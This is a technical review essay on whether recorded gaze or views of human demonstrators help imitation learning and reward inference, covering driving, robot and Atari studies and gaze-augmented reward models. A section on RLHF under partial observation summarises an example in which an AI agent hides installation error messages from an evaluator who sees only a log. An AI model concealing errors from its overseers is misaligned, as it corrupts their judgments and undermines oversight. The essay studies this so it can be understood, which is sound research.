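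The equation g = φ(ψ(o)) makes gaze a function of the recorded image. This rules out the perception explanation, which requires gaze to carry information that the image lacks. Under the equation, two drivers with the same image must have the same gaze, even if one of them saw someone walk behind the van ten seconds earlier. Someone who knew the function could compute gaze from the image without an eye tracker. The learner does not know the function in advance, so gaze recordings can still help training through feature selection, by showing which features to keep. Real gaze also depends on memory and expectation, and to that extent it violates the equation's assumption.

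### The case for real gaze

Real gaze beat every substitute on all six *GazeAct* tasks, by 4 to 10 points over predicted gaze. The comparison may understate its value. The prediction network could presumably process each camera view directly, while the researchers had to transfer the operator's gaze from the view on display and used the centre of the image when that failed. A good deal of the "real" gaze data was therefore the image centre, which did worse than no gaze target when used alone.

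The advantage has several possible sources, most of them compatible with feature selection. An operator knows that she is supposed to put the cup on the plate, as would a spectator who had read the instruction, but a network that predicts gaze from video has to infer the task from the movement. The network was also built for head-worn cameras and may do worse on views from a robot's wrist or from overhead. Some of the 6.3 points could still come from things only the operator knew, such as which edge of the towel she had decided to grasp. Pani and colleagues did not record spectators watching the same six tasks, so their results can't separate these possibilities.

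The strongest point in favour of the perception explanation is that these tasks hardly test it. Substitutes should fail when demonstrators have different private information but the same recorded image, and the published tasks include no such cases. Every operator who puts a cup on a plate has the same goal and can find the same cup. Operators did differ in which camera view they had open, but the transfer to the other views removes that difference from the training targets.

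The methods also have few ways to use information about what a demonstrator perceived. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* describes gaze in much earlier work as a privileged signal, meaning that the learner has it during training but not when it acts. Knowing what a demonstrator perceived could therefore help a policy only by changing how it learned from particular examples, such as one in which she drove past feet she had not seen. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded episodes with distracted demonstrators, which probably removed most of these examples.

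When a person knows something that the image lacks, gaze can convey it. In *Gaze2Act*, Zuo and colleagues had a robot pick up a hammer by the handle, head or neck, depending on where the user looked. It succeeded in 39 of 60 attempts. If users chose the three parts equally often and gave no other clue, a map computed from the scene alone would pick the right part only a third of the time. The system used gaze to mark the target in the image and also fed gaze directly into the part of the network that produces actions. With only the marking, the robot succeeded 28 times, and with only the direct input, 19 times. But these users were signalling an intention on purpose, whereas a driver who glances under a van is not trying to tell anyone what she found.

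### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A driving simulator could create the missing cases. The saved video of every run would show a parked van with feet visible beneath it. In a random half of the runs, software would erase the feet from the driver's display, much as Zisselman and colleagues hid the hole from their robot operators. The logs of two drivers could then contain identical images until one driver braked and the other did not. A second set of runs would show every driver exactly what the log records.

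The researchers would train the same learner with maps from each of four sources: the driver's own gaze, the gaze of a driver from the other half, the gaze of spectators watching the saved video, and a vision-language model. They would keep the loss, the blurring and the spread over time fixed. They would tune the weight separately for each source and repeat the training several times, because both *GazeAct* and *AutoFocus-IL* show that such choices can matter more than the source. Unlike in *AutoFocus-IL*, the vision-language model could not be told the driver's action, since that would give away the answer.

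The test should give the learner a new run's video and map, cut off just before the driver reacts, and have it predict whether she will brake. The finished policy's driving score would be the wrong measure. Spectators would look at the feet in nearly every run, so their gaze could not distinguish the half in which the driver's display showed feet from the half in which it didn't. The driver's own gaze might, because people tend to look longer at feet than at bare tarmac, although some drivers would check under the van and find nothing.

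If gaze helps only through feature selection, the driver's gaze should do no better than a good spectator's in either set of runs. If it also carries information about what she saw, it should have a clear advantage when the displays differ and little or none when they match. An equal advantage in both sets would suggest that she simply marks useful regions more accurately than the substitutes do.

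## How much reward ambiguity would a perfect record remove?

Researchers can predict that a driver will brake without knowing why. If the researchers in that simulator could log exactly what reached the driver's eyes on every pass, the learner would have a better basis for inferring her reward. The improvement can partly be calculated, because most modern IRL methods compare candidate rewards by how probable each one makes the recorded actions.

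### The likelihood of an action

If the log leaves out the driver's view, the learner has to average over everything she might have seen:

P(a | x, R) = Σₒ P(o | x) · π(a | bₒ, R)

Here x is the part of the scene that the log does contain, such as the van's position, and o is a possible view. The belief she would form from that view is bₒ, and π is the probability that someone with that belief and the reward R takes action a. If the log includes her view, only one term is left:

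P(a | o, R) = π(a | bₒ, R)

Recording the view therefore means the learner no longer needs P(o | x), which it often doesn't have. Without a record, the learner must estimate how often people stand behind vans with their feet showing, and a wrong estimate can lead it to infer the wrong reward. But the belief bₒ appears in both formulas, so even with a perfect record the learner needs a theory of what the demonstrator would conclude from the view.

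Over a whole drive, averaging across the driver's possible views becomes unwieldy. With two possible views at each of 20 vans, there are more than a million possible sequences. The learner can't safely treat the vans separately, because seeing feet under one van may make the driver more cautious at the next. With a perfect record of what the driver saw, the learner has only one sequence to consider.

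### One driver, two explanations

The learner starts with even odds on two hypotheses about the driver. If she is protective, she cares about pedestrians and brakes with probability 0.9 when she has seen feet and 0.1 when she hasn't. If she is unhurried, she just likes going slowly and brakes with probability 0.7 either way. Feet are in her view on 20% of passes.

A protective driver then brakes on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of passes. If the log shows only that she braked once, the probability that she is protective falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.7), or 27%. If it also shows that she had seen feet, the probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56%. The table gives the probability that she is protective after a single pass.

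| What the log shows about her view | She brakes | She drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 71% |
| She saw feet | 56% | 25% |
| She saw no feet | 12.5% | 75% |

Passes in which the driver sees no feet are more informative about which kind of driver it is, because both kinds usually brake when they see feet, but only the unhurried kind usually brakes when they don't.

With many passes and a known 20% rate, the learner can tell the two drivers apart without the record by counting how often they brake, since the unhurried driver brakes on 70% of passes and the protective one on 26%. Based on the average change in the log-odds per pass, a learner watching a protective driver reaches odds of 100 to 1 that the driver is protective after about 7 passes with recorded views and about 11 without.

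If the learner does not know how often the protective driver sees feet, it needs the record to tell her apart from the unhurried driver. If she sees feet on 75% of passes, she brakes on 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 70% of all passes, exactly as often as the unhurried driver. The table shows what to expect from 400 passes if she sees feet on 75% of them.

| | Braked after seeing feet (300 passes) | Braked after seeing none (100 passes) | Total |
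|---|---|---|---|
| Protective | 270 | 10 | 280 |
| Unhurried | 210 | 70 | 280 |

A log of actions alone contains only the total, so four million passes would be no better than 400. With recorded views, about 16 passes bring the odds to 100 to 1.

Knowing the rate helps only because the example has just two hypotheses. At the 20% rate, a driver who brakes at random on 26% of passes would brake as often as the protective driver, so the learner could not tell them apart without the record. It would have only one braking frequency from which to estimate both the chance of braking when feet are in view and the chance of braking when they are not.

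### Replacing the view with a gaze record

Now suppose the log shows that feet were visible and that the driver looked at them. Looking does not guarantee noticing. The take-in rate q is the probability that something she looks at actually enters her belief. After looking at feet, a protective driver brakes with probability

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

Suppose the learner finds that she brakes after half of these looks. That fits q = 0.5 and the original reward, under which she brakes 90% of the time once she notices feet. It also fits q = 1 and a weaker concern for pedestrians, under which she brakes only 50% of the time once she notices them. More generally, if r is the probability that she brakes after noticing feet, every pair with q(r − 0.1) = 0.4 fits equally well, including q = 0.67 with r = 0.7.

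The gaze record narrows the possibilities. Neither probability can exceed 1, so r must be at least 0.5 and q at least 0.44. If the log also includes looks at bare tarmac, the learner can rule out the unhurried hypothesis, because an unhurried driver would brake after 70% of those looks and this driver brakes after 10%. The learner can then tell that the driver cares about pedestrians, but not how much. More looks at the same kind of scene would only make the 50% estimate more precise. To learn how much the driver cares, the learner needs a separate measurement of q, or some passes on which the pedestrian is impossible to miss.

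### What full observation leaves open

The van example has only a few candidate rewards. With no such restriction, the reward stays ambiguous even when the demonstrator sees the entire state and the learner knows that she does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how ambiguous. Their demonstrator is "entropy-regularised", which means that she gets a small bonus for varying her actions. She therefore chooses better actions more often but never settles on one, and a constant λ sets how random she is. The learner knows λ, the discount factor γ, the transition probabilities T and her complete policy π. Every reward f that fits has the form

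f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v(s) is the total future reward she expects from state s onwards. The learner can choose any v at all, and the formula will give a reward that produces exactly the observed policy. One number per state is therefore free.

The ambiguity arises because someone may choose an action for its own sake or for its consequences. If the driver brakes 90% of the time when she sees feet, and λ = 1, braking must be worth log 9, or about 2.2 units, more to her than driving on. If braking cuts the chance of a collision from 10% to zero, and γ is close to 1, two rewards could explain this. She may like braking itself by 2.2 units, or she may be indifferent to braking itself and rate a collision 22 units worse than a safe pass. Both rewards produce the same driving on this road.

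The two rewards lead to different behavior on ice. If the driver knows that braking there makes no difference to the chance of a collision, she still brakes 90% of the time under the reward for braking itself, but 50% of the time under the reward for avoiding collisions. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough in general to determine the reward up to an added constant, provided that the actions' effects differ enough between them. Two demonstrators with the same reward but different discount factors can also be enough. In practice, the two environments should differ a lot, because if they are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward.

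A deadline can also remove some of the ambiguity. In a task of fixed length with a known final payoff, the demonstrator has less future to consider as the end approaches, so her last actions mostly reflect immediate rewards. Cao and colleagues show that the changes in her policy over time can determine her reward, provided that the reward stays the same throughout and her actions can lead to a sufficiently varied mix of states.

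In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the experimenter choose the environments. They separate ambiguity that is only a matter of representation from ambiguity that further experiments can remove. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because they lead to the same behaviour in every environment. If the experimenter can set the transition probabilities freely, a small number of well-chosen environments removes all ambiguity except scale and starting point, with one exception. No experiment can rule out that the demonstrator is indifferent to everything, because she is assumed to act optimally and any behaviour is optimal for someone with no preferences.

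Recording observations can't remove this ambiguity, because none of it comes from missing observations. Suppose we add φ(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) φ(s′) to the driver's reward, where φ is any function of the state. Over a long drive, the added terms cancel from one step to the next, and what remains depends only on where she started. Her choices therefore don't affect it, whatever she saw or believed along the way, as long as she correctly understands what her actions do. Even a perfect record of her beliefs, if one existed, would leave one free number per state, the value of φ.

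### People who judge from a partial view

The most developed theory of what a learner can infer from someone with a partial view is about people who judge behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train AI systems, a person compares two runs of a system and picks the better one, and a learner infers a reward from many such choices. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the case in which the person sees only part of each run.

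Let G be the return of a run, the discounted sum of its rewards. After an observation sequence o, the evaluator has a belief about what really happened, and (B·G)(o) is the return she expects under that belief. The matrix B contains her beliefs for every possible observation sequence. She prefers o to o′ with probability

σ(β[(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)])

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and β sets how consistently she picks the run she thinks is better.

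Suppose the learner knows what she observed, knows B and β, and has unlimited choices to learn from. Lang and colleagues prove that the returns compatible with her choices are exactly those of the form

G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

where c is a constant. The set ker B contains every change to the return that averages out to zero under her belief, whatever she has observed. The set im Γ contains the changes that some reward on individual states could produce. If only the zero change is in both sets, her choices determine the return up to a constant.

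In one example, an AI agent installs software and can hide error messages, while the evaluator sees only a log. When the installation succeeds, the log looks the same whether or not the agent hid errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value she places on the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. A reward with an enormous bonus for success with hidden errors, balanced by a penalty for success without them, fits every choice she makes. In a second example, the agent can switch on detailed logging. The evaluator still can't always tell what happened, but any change in value that a reward on individual states could produce would affect her choices, so nothing is ambiguous.

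Lang and colleagues simulated two versions of each example. A learner that assumed the evaluator saw everything never found the best policy, while a learner with the correct B found it in three of the four cases. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain in that case.

An appendix covers a learner that does not know what the evaluator observed. It knows the full runs and the probability of each observation, but it has only the choice frequencies averaged over what she might have seen. After undoing that averaging, it still has the same ambiguity, ker B ∩ im Γ, as a learner with a perfect record. A perfect record therefore removes the need to undo the averaging but does not reduce the ambiguity.

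Sometimes the averaging is easy to undo. If the view follows from the state by a fixed rule, the learner can compute it. For example, a learner with the full replay of a StarCraft game and the rules for the fog of war gains nothing from a separate record of what the fog hid. The learner can also do without a record if the observations are noisy versions of the true state, the noise can be reversed mathematically, and the evaluator updates by Bayes' rule from a prior that gives every run a nonzero probability. Both cases assume that the learner knows how the views arise, unlike the learner at the van, which did not know how often feet were in view.

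Lang and colleagues also give a small example in which a perfect record of views is useless. Each row of the table gives the chances of three views in one situation.

| Situation | View 1 | View 2 | View 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Y | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Z | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The chance of each view in Z is the average of its chances in X and Y. Suppose the evaluator thinks the three situations equally likely beforehand, and suppose the values of X and Y each rise by half a point while the value of Z falls by one point. After view 1, her beliefs in X, Y and Z are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 3, so the expected value changes by an amount proportional to 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. The changes also cancel after each of the other two views. She therefore makes the same choices under the old and new values, and the learner can't tell which set she holds even if it knows every view she had.

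These results concern comparisons, which are more informative than the demonstrations a driver gives. When the evaluator sees everything, her choices fix the return up to a constant, while a fully informed driver's actions still leave one free number per state. The examples in which the ambiguity vanishes are therefore a poor guide to how much ambiguity a driving log can remove. Lang and colleagues also find that if there is no ambiguity to begin with, small errors in the assumed beliefs B cause only small errors in the inferred return.

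### Matching the demonstrator without knowing her reward

A learner that only has to perform as well as the demonstrator may not need to know her reward. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives an exact test for a single decision. The test starts with a diagram that has an arrow from each cause to its effects, and removes the arrows that leave the action. If some set of the imitator's inputs blocks every remaining path between the action and the reward, the imitator can match the demonstrator's average performance by copying how her actions depend on those inputs. Otherwise, the diagram does not guarantee a match, although the particular numbers in the data sometimes make one possible.

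They illustrate the test with footage from drones above a motorway, which records the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights. A driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, and what the light indicates also affects whether her reaction was good. This creates a path from her action through the light to the reward that nothing in the footage blocks. In a worst-case version, the demonstrator's average reward is 1 and a perfect clone's is 0.5.

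If the hidden input affects only the action, cloning works. Suppose a driver speeds up when the radio plays a song she likes, and the song doesn't otherwise affect how well the drive goes. An imitator without the radio can reproduce her mix of speeds and will do as well as she does on average.

The feet under the van influence both the braking and the outcome, so they fail the test in the same way as the tail light. To pass it, the imitator must observe the feet while it is driving, so matching the driver's performance can require a sensor in the car. A record of her view that covers only the training data doesn't meet that requirement, but it is enough for the learner to infer her reward and decide whether she is protective or unhurried.

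For a series of decisions, Kumor and colleagues apply the test from the last action back to the first, assuming at each step that the imitator chooses all the later actions. The order matters because a good later action can make up for an earlier mistake. An imitator that copies each action separately can fail at the whole series if a later action depends on something the demonstrator knew when she took an earlier one.

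A long history can sometimes substitute for the missing record. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, describe drivers who slow down because the forecast warned of ice that they can't see on the road. A car without the forecast could still infer the ice from how it handles. But a car trained to imitate these drivers learns that fast driving goes with dry roads, so it may treat its own speed as evidence that there is no ice.

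Vuorio and colleagues measure this mistake with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which one is special and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. A clone starts by picking a machine at random. If the machine doesn't pay, the chance that it is the special one is about 8%. The clone puts it at 33%, because it treats its own random pick as if an expert had made it. The clone can avoid this mistake by learning only from how the machines respond. Vuorio and colleagues prove that a clone can learn to do this from demonstrations alone, but only if there are infinitely many of them, each is infinitely long, the hidden fact stays fixed within each one, and every combination of state and action keeps recurring.

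Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, start from cases in which an exact match is impossible and limit the shortfall instead. They separate facts that the expert knew and the data omits from noise that neither the expert nor the imitator could see. In their example of airline pricing, the experts know about seasonal demand, while fluctuating operating costs disturb the prices without their knowledge. The method predicts each action from the history up to k steps earlier, far enough back that the present noise has no connection with it. The imitator's total reward over T steps then falls short of the expert's by at most

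T²(c · ε · ν + 2δ)

where ε is the error in fitting the data, ν is larger when the older history says little about the present, and c reflects how much the noise disturbs the outcome. The last term, δ, measures how much of the expert's private knowledge the history fails to reveal. More demonstrations can reduce ε but not δ.

In the pricing simulation, the method came closest to the expert when k was 1. When k was 20, it did little better than a method that did not infer demand, because a history that ended 20 steps earlier contained little information about current demand. Shao and colleagues note that the expert's private knowledge remains unidentified. Their imitator learns the best average response to what the expert might have known.

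### What a perfect view record leaves out

In the van arithmetic, the driver's belief depended only on whether they saw feet. A real view record contains images, and two drivers can draw different conclusions from the same image because they had different expectations. Suppose a dark shape is four times as likely to appear under the van if someone is there than if nobody is. A driver who initially thought there was a 5% chance of a person would now put it at 17%, while one who thought there was a 50% chance, perhaps because the van is outside a school, would put it at 80%.

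Different combinations of expectations and rewards can then produce the same behavior. Say a driver brakes when the probability that someone is there, multiplied by how much she minds hitting a person, exceeds how much she minds the delay. The driver at 17% will respond to the dark shape exactly as the driver at 80% does if she minds hitting people 4.6 times as much. Even a perfect record of the view at this van cannot distinguish the two drivers, but records of other views can help. If a person is standing in the open, both drivers are nearly certain that someone is there, so any remaining difference in their braking reflects what they care about.

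Memory causes a similar problem, because the driver may act on things she learned before the recording began. She may have watched the van's owner walk off, or she may know that children play on this street. A log that started earlier would show more of what she had seen, but not whether she remembered it.

She also has to interpret what she sees, for example by judging whether the shoes belong to a pedestrian or a mechanic. Lang and colleagues point out that people don't form beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment, and suggest modelling only what she expects about the features that matter to her reward. That would be a smaller task than specifying her belief about every detail of the street, but the learner would have to know which features matter before it had learned the reward.

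She learns some things through senses other than sight. She heard the ice forecast on the radio, and the driver in the example by Kumor and colleagues heard a horn. A microphone in the car would record both sounds, but not the slight slip of the tyres that she feels through the steering wheel.

Finally, all the reward calculations assume a rule for turning beliefs and rewards into actions. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule, in which a person picks better options more often in a fixed mathematical proportion, is false in practice, and they expect real choices to cause problems at least as bad. Under this kind of rule, a driver who brakes 90% of the time could care strongly about pedestrians and choose erratically, or care half as much and choose twice as consistently. Lang and colleagues also cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a learner can't infer both a person's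 values and her way of choosing without further assumptions. If the driver is alert in the morning and tired in the evening, a learner that assumes she is equally consistent all day will conclude that she cares less about pedestrians on the way home.

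## Has gaze helped recover rewards in practice?

Researchers have rarely used a demonstrator's gaze to infer her reward. The most direct attempt is by Saran and colleagues, who recorded people pouring pasta for a robot. In a second task, participants placed a ladle on a table in a spot that fit two goals equally well. The experimenters had set the goal, so they could check whether gaze helped a learner find it.

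### One spot, two instructions

A yellow bowl and a red plate stood side by side with a gap between them, and two cups stood elsewhere on the table. Each participant placed the ladle twice, once when told to put it to the right of the bowl and once when told to put it to the left of the plate. Both instructions lead to the gap, so a learner that knows only where the ladle ended up can't tell which one the person was following. The difference matters once somebody moves the plate away from the bowl, because the two instructions then lead to different places.

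In video demonstrations, participants held the ladle themselves in front of the robot's camera. In kinesthetic teaching, they moved the robot's arm through the task by hand. Of the 20 participants, 16 provided usable data for this task.

On average, participants looked longer at the plate or the bowl when the instruction mentioned it. The difference was statistically significant in the videos, but when people moved the robot's arm, it was significant only for those who had never worked with one. People moving the arm also kept glancing at its gripper. In the pouring task, their gaze switched between objects 12 times as often as in the videos, although the demonstrations with the arm also took minutes instead of seconds.

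### Adding gaze to Bayesian IRL

Bayesian IRL gives every candidate reward a probability instead of settling on one:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

P(R) is how plausible the reward R is before the learner sees any demonstrations, and P(D | R) is how probable R makes the demonstrations D. The method assumes that the demonstrator picks each action a in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(c · Q(s, a)). Q is the total reward she can expect if she takes that action and acts optimally afterwards, and c sets how reliably she picks the best option. Placing a ladle involves a single choice, so Q is the reward for the chosen spot.

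Saran and colleagues build each candidate reward from soft patches around the objects:

R(x) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · exp(−‖x − cᵢⱼ‖² / σᵢ²)

Here x is the ladle's position. Each object i has five patches, one at its centre and four around it. Patch j is centred at cᵢⱼ and has weight wᵢⱼ, and σᵢ sets its width. The reward for "to the right of the bowl" gives a weight of 0.5 to each of the two patches on the bowl's right side and zero to all others. That reward is high in the gap between the bowl and the plate, and so is the reward for "to the left of the plate", so P(D | R) is nearly the same for both.

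To break the tie, the researchers replace P(R) with a term that depends on the gaze record G:

P(R | G) = −Σᵢⱼ Iᵢⱼ · fᵢ / fⱼ

In this formula, i and j are objects, and fᵢ is the time the person spent looking at object i. Iᵢⱼ is 1 if she looked longer at i than at j but the reward gives i less total weight than j, and 0 otherwise. The term therefore penalises rewards that give more weight to an object she looked at less.

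As printed, this can't be a probability, because it is zero for a reward that agrees perfectly with the gaze and negative for every other reward. It makes sense as a penalty, for example if it is added to the logarithm of the probability. If a participant looks at the bowl for three seconds and the plate for one, a reward centred on the bowl gets no penalty and one centred on the plate gets −3, so the gaze favours the bowl by a factor of e³, or about 20.

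The penalty changes abruptly when the looking times are close. If she looks at the bowl for 2 seconds and the plate for 1.9, the factor is still about 2.9 in favour of the bowl, but another tenth of a second on the plate would remove that advantage. The ratio is also undefined if she never looks at one of the objects.

### Results on new layouts

To test the inferred rewards, the researchers moved the bowl and plate into 100 different arrangements in simulation and had a planner place the ladle where each inferred reward was highest. They scored each placement by its policy loss, which is the true reward of the best possible placement minus the true reward of the chosen one. Because the true weights sum to 1 and no patch rises above 1, the loss can't exceed 1.

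| Demonstrations | Instruction | Loss without gaze | Loss with gaze | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five videos | Right of the bowl | 0.678 | 0.046 | 93% |
| Five videos | Left of the plate | 0.036 | 0.021 | 42% |
| Five with the arm | Right of the bowl | 0.619 | 0.329 | 47% |
| Five with the arm | Left of the plate | 0.081 | 0.032 | 60% |
| One video | Right of the bowl | 0.486 | 0.098 | 80% |
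| One video | Left of the plate | 0.184 | 0.120 | 35% |
| One with the arm | Right of the bowl | 0.073 | 0.043 | 41% |
| One with the arm | Left of the plate | 0.666 | 0.225 | 66% |

The paper's headline figure, a 67.4% improvement with video demonstrations, is the unweighted mean of the 93% and 42% reductions, so it gives equal weight to a fall of 0.632 and a fall of 0.015. If we add the losses for both instructions instead, the total falls from 0.714 to 0.067, or by 91%.

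Both instructions produce nearly the same demonstrations, so a learner without gaze will infer nearly the same reward from either and can't be right about both. With five videos it apparently settled on the plate, and with one arm demonstration it settled on the bowl. Its average loss over the two instructions, shown in the column without gaze, was between 0.33 and 0.37 in all four cases, so five demonstrations were no better than one. The theory of identifiability predicts this when every new demonstration fits both rewards equally well.

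Gaze reduced the loss in all eight comparisons. This is evidence of reward recovery because the researchers knew the true reward and tested in layouts where the rival rewards lead to different placements. But the experiment was small and involved only one ambiguity, the paper's table has no error bars, and the researchers didn't try a substitute such as another participant's gaze. The instructions may also have made the task easier, since someone who has just heard "the red plate" will look for a red plate. People demonstrating a task in ordinary life usually haven't just heard the name of the object that matters.

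### Knowing the goal and knowing what she knew

Gaze helped here because it revealed which goal the person had. Participants could see everything important, including the bowl, the plate and the gap, and the learner also knew where these were. No participant had information that another lacked, and none held a false belief about the table, so the experiment can't show whether gaze helps a learner work out what a demonstrator knew.

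The gaze penalty assumes that people look longest at whatever their goal concerns, so it could even mislead a learner when they are looking because they lack information. The driver approaching the parked van may look at it for a long time because she can't tell whether somebody is behind it. A learner using this penalty would then favour a reward centred on vans, which is the mistake the gaze record was supposed to prevent.

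Avoidance also causes trouble. If a cook watches a hot pan so that she can keep the ladle away from it, the correct reward has negative weights around the pan. The accompanying text refers to the size of the weights, but the printed formula adds them with their signs, so it would penalize the correct reward for giving a low total to the pan she watched closely.

### Learning a reward from ranked play

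Saran and Short tried gaze with a different kind of reward learning. T-REX, which is short for Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation, learns from recordings ranked from worst to best. A network looks at the screen and outputs a reward for each moment, and the rewards over a short stretch of play add up to a total. Training adjusts the network so that better stretches get higher totals. If stretch B has a total of r_B and stretch A has r_A, the model's probability that B is better is

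exp(r_B) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

With totals of 3 and 1, for example, this probability is 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct ranking. A separate agent then learns to play by maximizing the learned reward. Because the agent doesn't copy anyone's moves, it can play better than the people in the recordings.

Saran and Short added their gaze penalty, CGL, to the reward network's loss so that the network would respond to the parts of the screen where a player would look. The gaze maps came from a network trained on recorded gaze, as in their cloning experiments. With 30 minutes of play per game, the agents scored higher with CGL in 15 of 20 Atari games, and the reported average gain was 390%.

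That average covers only 16 games, because plain T-REX scored zero in the other four and a percentage gain from zero is undefined. The average also depends heavily on Frostbite, where the score rose from 1 to 37, a gain of 3,567%. A score of 37 is still very poor, since behaviour cloning with CGL reached almost 3,000 in the same game with half as much data. Without Frostbite the average gain is about 177%, and the median over the 16 games is about 71%.

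With 300 minutes of play, the average gain was similar, at 374%, but the median was only about 36%. A different game, Demon Attack, dominated the average, with CGL raising the score from 463 to 17,589. Plain T-REX had scored 3,846 there with a tenth of the data, so its 463 looks like an unlucky run. In Phoenix, CGL raised the score by 66% with the smaller dataset but halved it with the larger one.

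These results are from 2020 and are about game scores. Saran and Short also show maps of what the reward network responded to. In Breakout, CGL made the network respond to the ball, but in Ms. Pac-Man the network failed to respond to both of the places where a player would look. They don't report how closely the learned reward followed the game's real score on new play, which they could have checked by having the network rank stretches of play it had not seen in training.

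An agent's score is still better evidence about the reward here than in behaviour cloning, because the agent has only the learned reward to guide it. In Breakout, CGL raised the score from 46 to 387, about the same as a well-known agent that learned from the game's actual score. The learned reward must therefore have been useful, but it was not necessarily correct, because an agent rewarded only for keeping the ball in play would also break many bricks.

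The researchers also ranked the stretches of play by the game's own score, so the network was learning to reconstruct that score. If a player ignored the points and tried to see as much of the maze as possible, her play would rank low and T-REX would learn nothing about what she wanted. The experiment therefore can't show whether gaze reveals a player's own aims, even though it uses IRL.

### Little work since 2020

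No later published experiment seems to infer a demonstrator's task reward from her recorded gaze. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* reviews earlier ways of using gaze in training, all of which guide a policy. Ishida and colleagues cite several robot studies that used gaze for imitation but only one that used it for reward learning, and their description of it matches the ladle study.

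*Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) applied IRL to eye movements themselves, in people searching pictures for a particular kind of object. The method treats each eye movement as an action and infers a reward for looking at different parts of the picture. It predicted the order in which people looked at things better than the comparison models did. But the researchers already knew the task, and the reward explains where someone looks while doing it. In the van example, such a reward might explain why the driver looks under the van, but not how much she minds hitting a pedestrian.

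### Predicted reading time in language models

Since then, gaze and reward learning have mostly met in language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and a network called a reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. For a prompt x, a preferred reply y₁ and a rejected reply y₂, the training loss is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

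where r is the score and σ turns the difference into a probability. This is the same rule that T-REX uses for stretches of play.

Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Eye to AI*, added reading behaviour to the reward model's input. Their method, GazeReward, uses up to five features for each word:

- how long the reader's first fixation on the word lasts
- how much time she spends before moving on to the right, including any time spent going back
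- her total reading time for the word
- how many times she fixates on it
- what proportion of readers fixate on it at all

A small network converts these numbers into the format the language model uses for text. The method then either places the converted numbers next to the text, between special markers, or adds them to the numbers that represent each word.

Two existing models predict the gaze features from the text. They were trained on recordings of other people reading other texts, and nobody recorded the eye movements of the people who compared the replies. The table shows how often each reward model picked the reply that people preferred, in two collections of human comparisons. The gaze columns give the best result among the versions the researchers tried.

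| Base model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9% | 70.2% | 54.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 71.5% | 53.3% | 62.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3% | 71.0% | 54.1% | 58.7% |

Every version with gaze features did better than the same model without them, on average over three training runs. The paper's introduction describes the gains as "over 10%", but this is a relative figure, and the largest gain in the table is 9.1 percentage points. The text-only models were also weak, doing only slightly better than chance on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, a separate test, the text-only Mistral model picked the better reply 41.2% of the time, worse than chance, and gaze features raised this to 60.5%.

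As with the predicted gaze maps for robots, the gains can't come from knowing what the raters looked at, because the predictors use only text that the reward model already has. The predictors may still help by adding something learned elsewhere, such as which words readers tend to dwell on. This would be a form of feature selection, which could be useful to a reward model with only about 6,000 comparisons to learn from.

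Lopez-Cardona and colleagues acknowledge that their models have slightly more parameters than the text-only ones, so some of the gain might not depend on gaze even in this sense. They don't report a test that replaces gaze with meaningless features, which would show how much the extra parameters contribute.

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) ran a test of this kind on a different problem, answering questions about charts and pictures. A model trained with human gaze got 55.9% of the answers right. When the researchers shuffled the gaze between examples, so that it no longer matched the picture, accuracy was 55.8%, though the model's agreement with human gaze fell to almost nothing. GazeReward might behave differently, but this result shows why the control matters.

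### Spreading the gaze over nearby words

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, refined GazeReward by using a fact about reading. Someone reading English takes in information from about 3 or 4 letters to the left of the point where her eyes rest, and about 14 or 15 to the right. GazeReward assigns all the reading time to the word she is looking at. The new method spreads it over the neighbours, and the share that goes from word j to word i is proportional to

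exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²)

with one value of σ for words to the left and another for words to the right. (Strictly, these are tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.) The model learns both values during training. It also keeps the total reading time unchanged, so a word with a long predicted reading time simply shares some of it with the words around it.

With Llama 3 8B and the gaze features placed next to the text, accuracy on OASST1 rose from 69.2% to 74.8%, averaged over six training runs. On HelpSteer2 it rose from 59.5% to 62.6%. Both baselines are GazeReward rather than a text-only model, so these gains measure the effect of the spreading, not of gaze itself.

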